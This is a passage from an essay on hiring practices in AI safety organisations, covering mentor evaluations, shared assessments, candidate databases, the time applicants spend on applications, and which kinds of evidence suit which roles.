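A mentor's opinion currently helps a fellow most with employers who know the mentor. Some of the people MATS interviewed proposed that every fellow leave with a standard evaluation of qualities such as research taste, speed, communication and independence. An employer on another continent could then use the mentor's observations without knowing the mentor.

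The form would take perhaps an hour to fill in. It would fail if mentors gave everyone high marks, which they have reason to do because fellows want jobs, mentors like their fellows, and programmes advertise how many participants find work. A score of eight out of ten is informative only if the employer knows how often the mentor gives an eight. Programmes could publish each mentor's past distribution of scores, or ask mentors to rank their fellows and describe an event that supports each judgment.

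Even honest evaluations would leave out everyone who never got a place. Employers could invite other applicants to have a former manager complete the same form, but a manager at a hospital or bank will have standards the employer doesn't know.

### One assessment for several employers

If five organisations want an operations manager, a strong candidate may take five similar tests, and a shared assessment would let them take just one. Someone Linnik and Ismaili interviewed described a precedent, the US government's former Presidential Management Fellowship. Graduates in any subject took one national assessment of whether they could write, analyse a problem, make recommendations and work with others. Every federal agency recognised a pass, and those who got a post then had two paid years to see whether they suited the work.

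That scheme served a single employer, the federal government. AI safety organisations would have to agree on what to test, who would pay and whom to trust with the marking. Each would probably still want its own final interview.

More seriously, employers who share a test would all make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five employers wrongly rejects 40% of suitable candidates. If their errors are independent, a suitable person who applies to all five has only a 1% chance of failing everywhere (0.4⁵). If all five use one test with the same error rate, the chance is 40%. Employers could reduce this risk by sharing candidates' answers instead of a verdict, so that each could mark them for its own purposes, and by letting people retake the test.

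### Passing on strong candidates, and labelling new ones

Employers and fellowships already know of good people they had no room for. Zurek suggests several low-effort ways to use that knowledge. A rejection letter could tell candidates that they met the standard and list similar programmes still accepting applications. A programme could let applicants whom another programme narrowly rejected go straight to its second round. Organisations could also keep a common database of strong applicants, since many application forms already ask for permission to share details.

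A shared candidate database would be most useful between programmes with different requirements, since a candidate who is a poor match for one might suit another. Its main drawback is the work of keeping the records accurate and private. It could also become another insiders' list if organisations trusted only the names that came from well-known employers. Candidates would need to be able to see and correct their entries, because an unfavourable note could hurt their chances throughout a very small field.

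Bolte, Immorlica and Jackson make a nearly opposite proposal in *The Role of Referrals in Immobility, Inequality, and Inefficiency in Labor Markets*. A hiring website could show which applicants have never had a chance at a job through a referral, so that employers would no longer mistake them for people other employers had rejected.

In the earlier example of 100 people and 40 referrals, the last 20 employers found 7.5 suitable people on average by drawing at random from the open pool. If they could draw only from the 60 people without a referral, they would find ten on average, and each suitable person in that group would have a 33% chance of a job instead of 25%. Bolte and colleagues prove more generally that when one group starts with more than its share of jobs, labels identifying people without a referral raise both total output and the other group's employment. Output rises by more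 than it would if employers could favour the disadvantaged group directly.

The gain depends on rejections being informative, but AI safety employers often reject people they would have been glad to hire. A "never assessed" label would also mark everyone without it as a probable reject, which would harm the near misses whom Zurek wants organisations to refer to each other. The label and the referrals are compatible only if the record shows how far each person got and why they stopped. Without that detail, sharing near misses is safer than using the label, and employers can help newcomers by reserving some tests for people no one in the field has assessed.

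### What formal hiring costs applicants

Careful assessment can heavily burden the candidates it is supposed to help. The candidate who went through eight stages in eight months spent eight hours on the two work tests alone, and said a more senior post in another industry would have required less.

Linnik and Ismaili estimated how much time applicants together can spend on a single vacancy. If 500 people each spend four hours applying, they spend 2,000 hours in total, 1,996 of them spent by people who don't get the job. Even if AI wrote 90% of the applications with hardly any human effort, the remaining 50 people would spend 200 hours. These figures are illustrative, but five interviewees complained that applications took much longer than employers said they would. Woods and Amber Dawn put the employer's time at between a dozen and just over 100 hours per hire, so applicants together may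 easily spend 20 times as much.

Employers have little reason to notice how much time applicants spend, because it isn't their own time. Network hiring avoids nearly all of this, which is a real advantage. But an open round needn't take 2,000 hours. If 500 people fill in a ten-minute form, 20 do a two-hour test and three finalists spend a day with the team, applicants spend about 150 hours altogether. The short form would have to be reasonably informative, with questions about specific past work. Woods and Amber Dawn suggest having applicants rate their own knowledge of effective altruism from one to five. Those ratings are quick to sort but mainly reward confidence and familiarity.

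Stopping earlier also saves time. One of Linnik and Ismaili's interviewees had seen large technology companies make an offer to the first candidate who met every requirement. Woods advises against hurrying, having once made an offer during an interview and then met a much better candidate. An employer that hires the first person to score at least 1.5 standard deviations above average will need to test about 15 people. At an accuracy of 0.5, the formula gives an expected hire 0.97 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.12 for the best of 50. For many jobs the time saved is worth that difference, provided that the employer sees candidates in random order. If it starts with its friends, it may fill the job before it tests any strangers.

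### Different jobs need different evidence

Finance and legal posts require little knowledge of AI safety. An accountant's skill is fairly easy to test, and many accountants have professional qualifications and managers who can describe their work, so there is little reason to fill such a post through friends. Larger organisations have more such posts, while in a team of five the person who does the accounts may also plan events and advise the director.

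Programme management and field-building need more context, so an employer can reasonably test what candidates know about the field. It could give candidates descriptions of three training programmes, ask which one deserves more money, and mark their reasoning. A promising outsider could also start with a paid period of learning, as Zurek did on a six-month fellowship before becoming a field-builder.

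Policy organisations often need experience that the field's own network lacks. The people MATS interviewed wanted candidates who understood how agencies and legislatures work, and thought people learned this more by working in government than by reading. For these jobs, a search confined to AI safety circles excludes many of the people most likely to have the main qualification.

At AI companies, the staff who build safety measures into finished products need to know large internal software systems. MATS reports that companies rely heavily on their own engineers for this work. Outsiders cannot study those systems, so advertising the jobs publicly would help only if the company were willing to teach the systems to experienced engineers from elsewhere.

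The case for relying on personal knowledge of a candidate is strongest in sensitive research, where one mistake can expose confidential models or dangerous biological information. An employer should speak to people who have seen how the candidate handled secrets, wherever they worked. It can also give a new researcher limited access at first and extend it over several months. This slows the work and takes a supervisor's time, but it protects the employer if it has misplaced its trust, whether the new researcher is a friend or a stranger.
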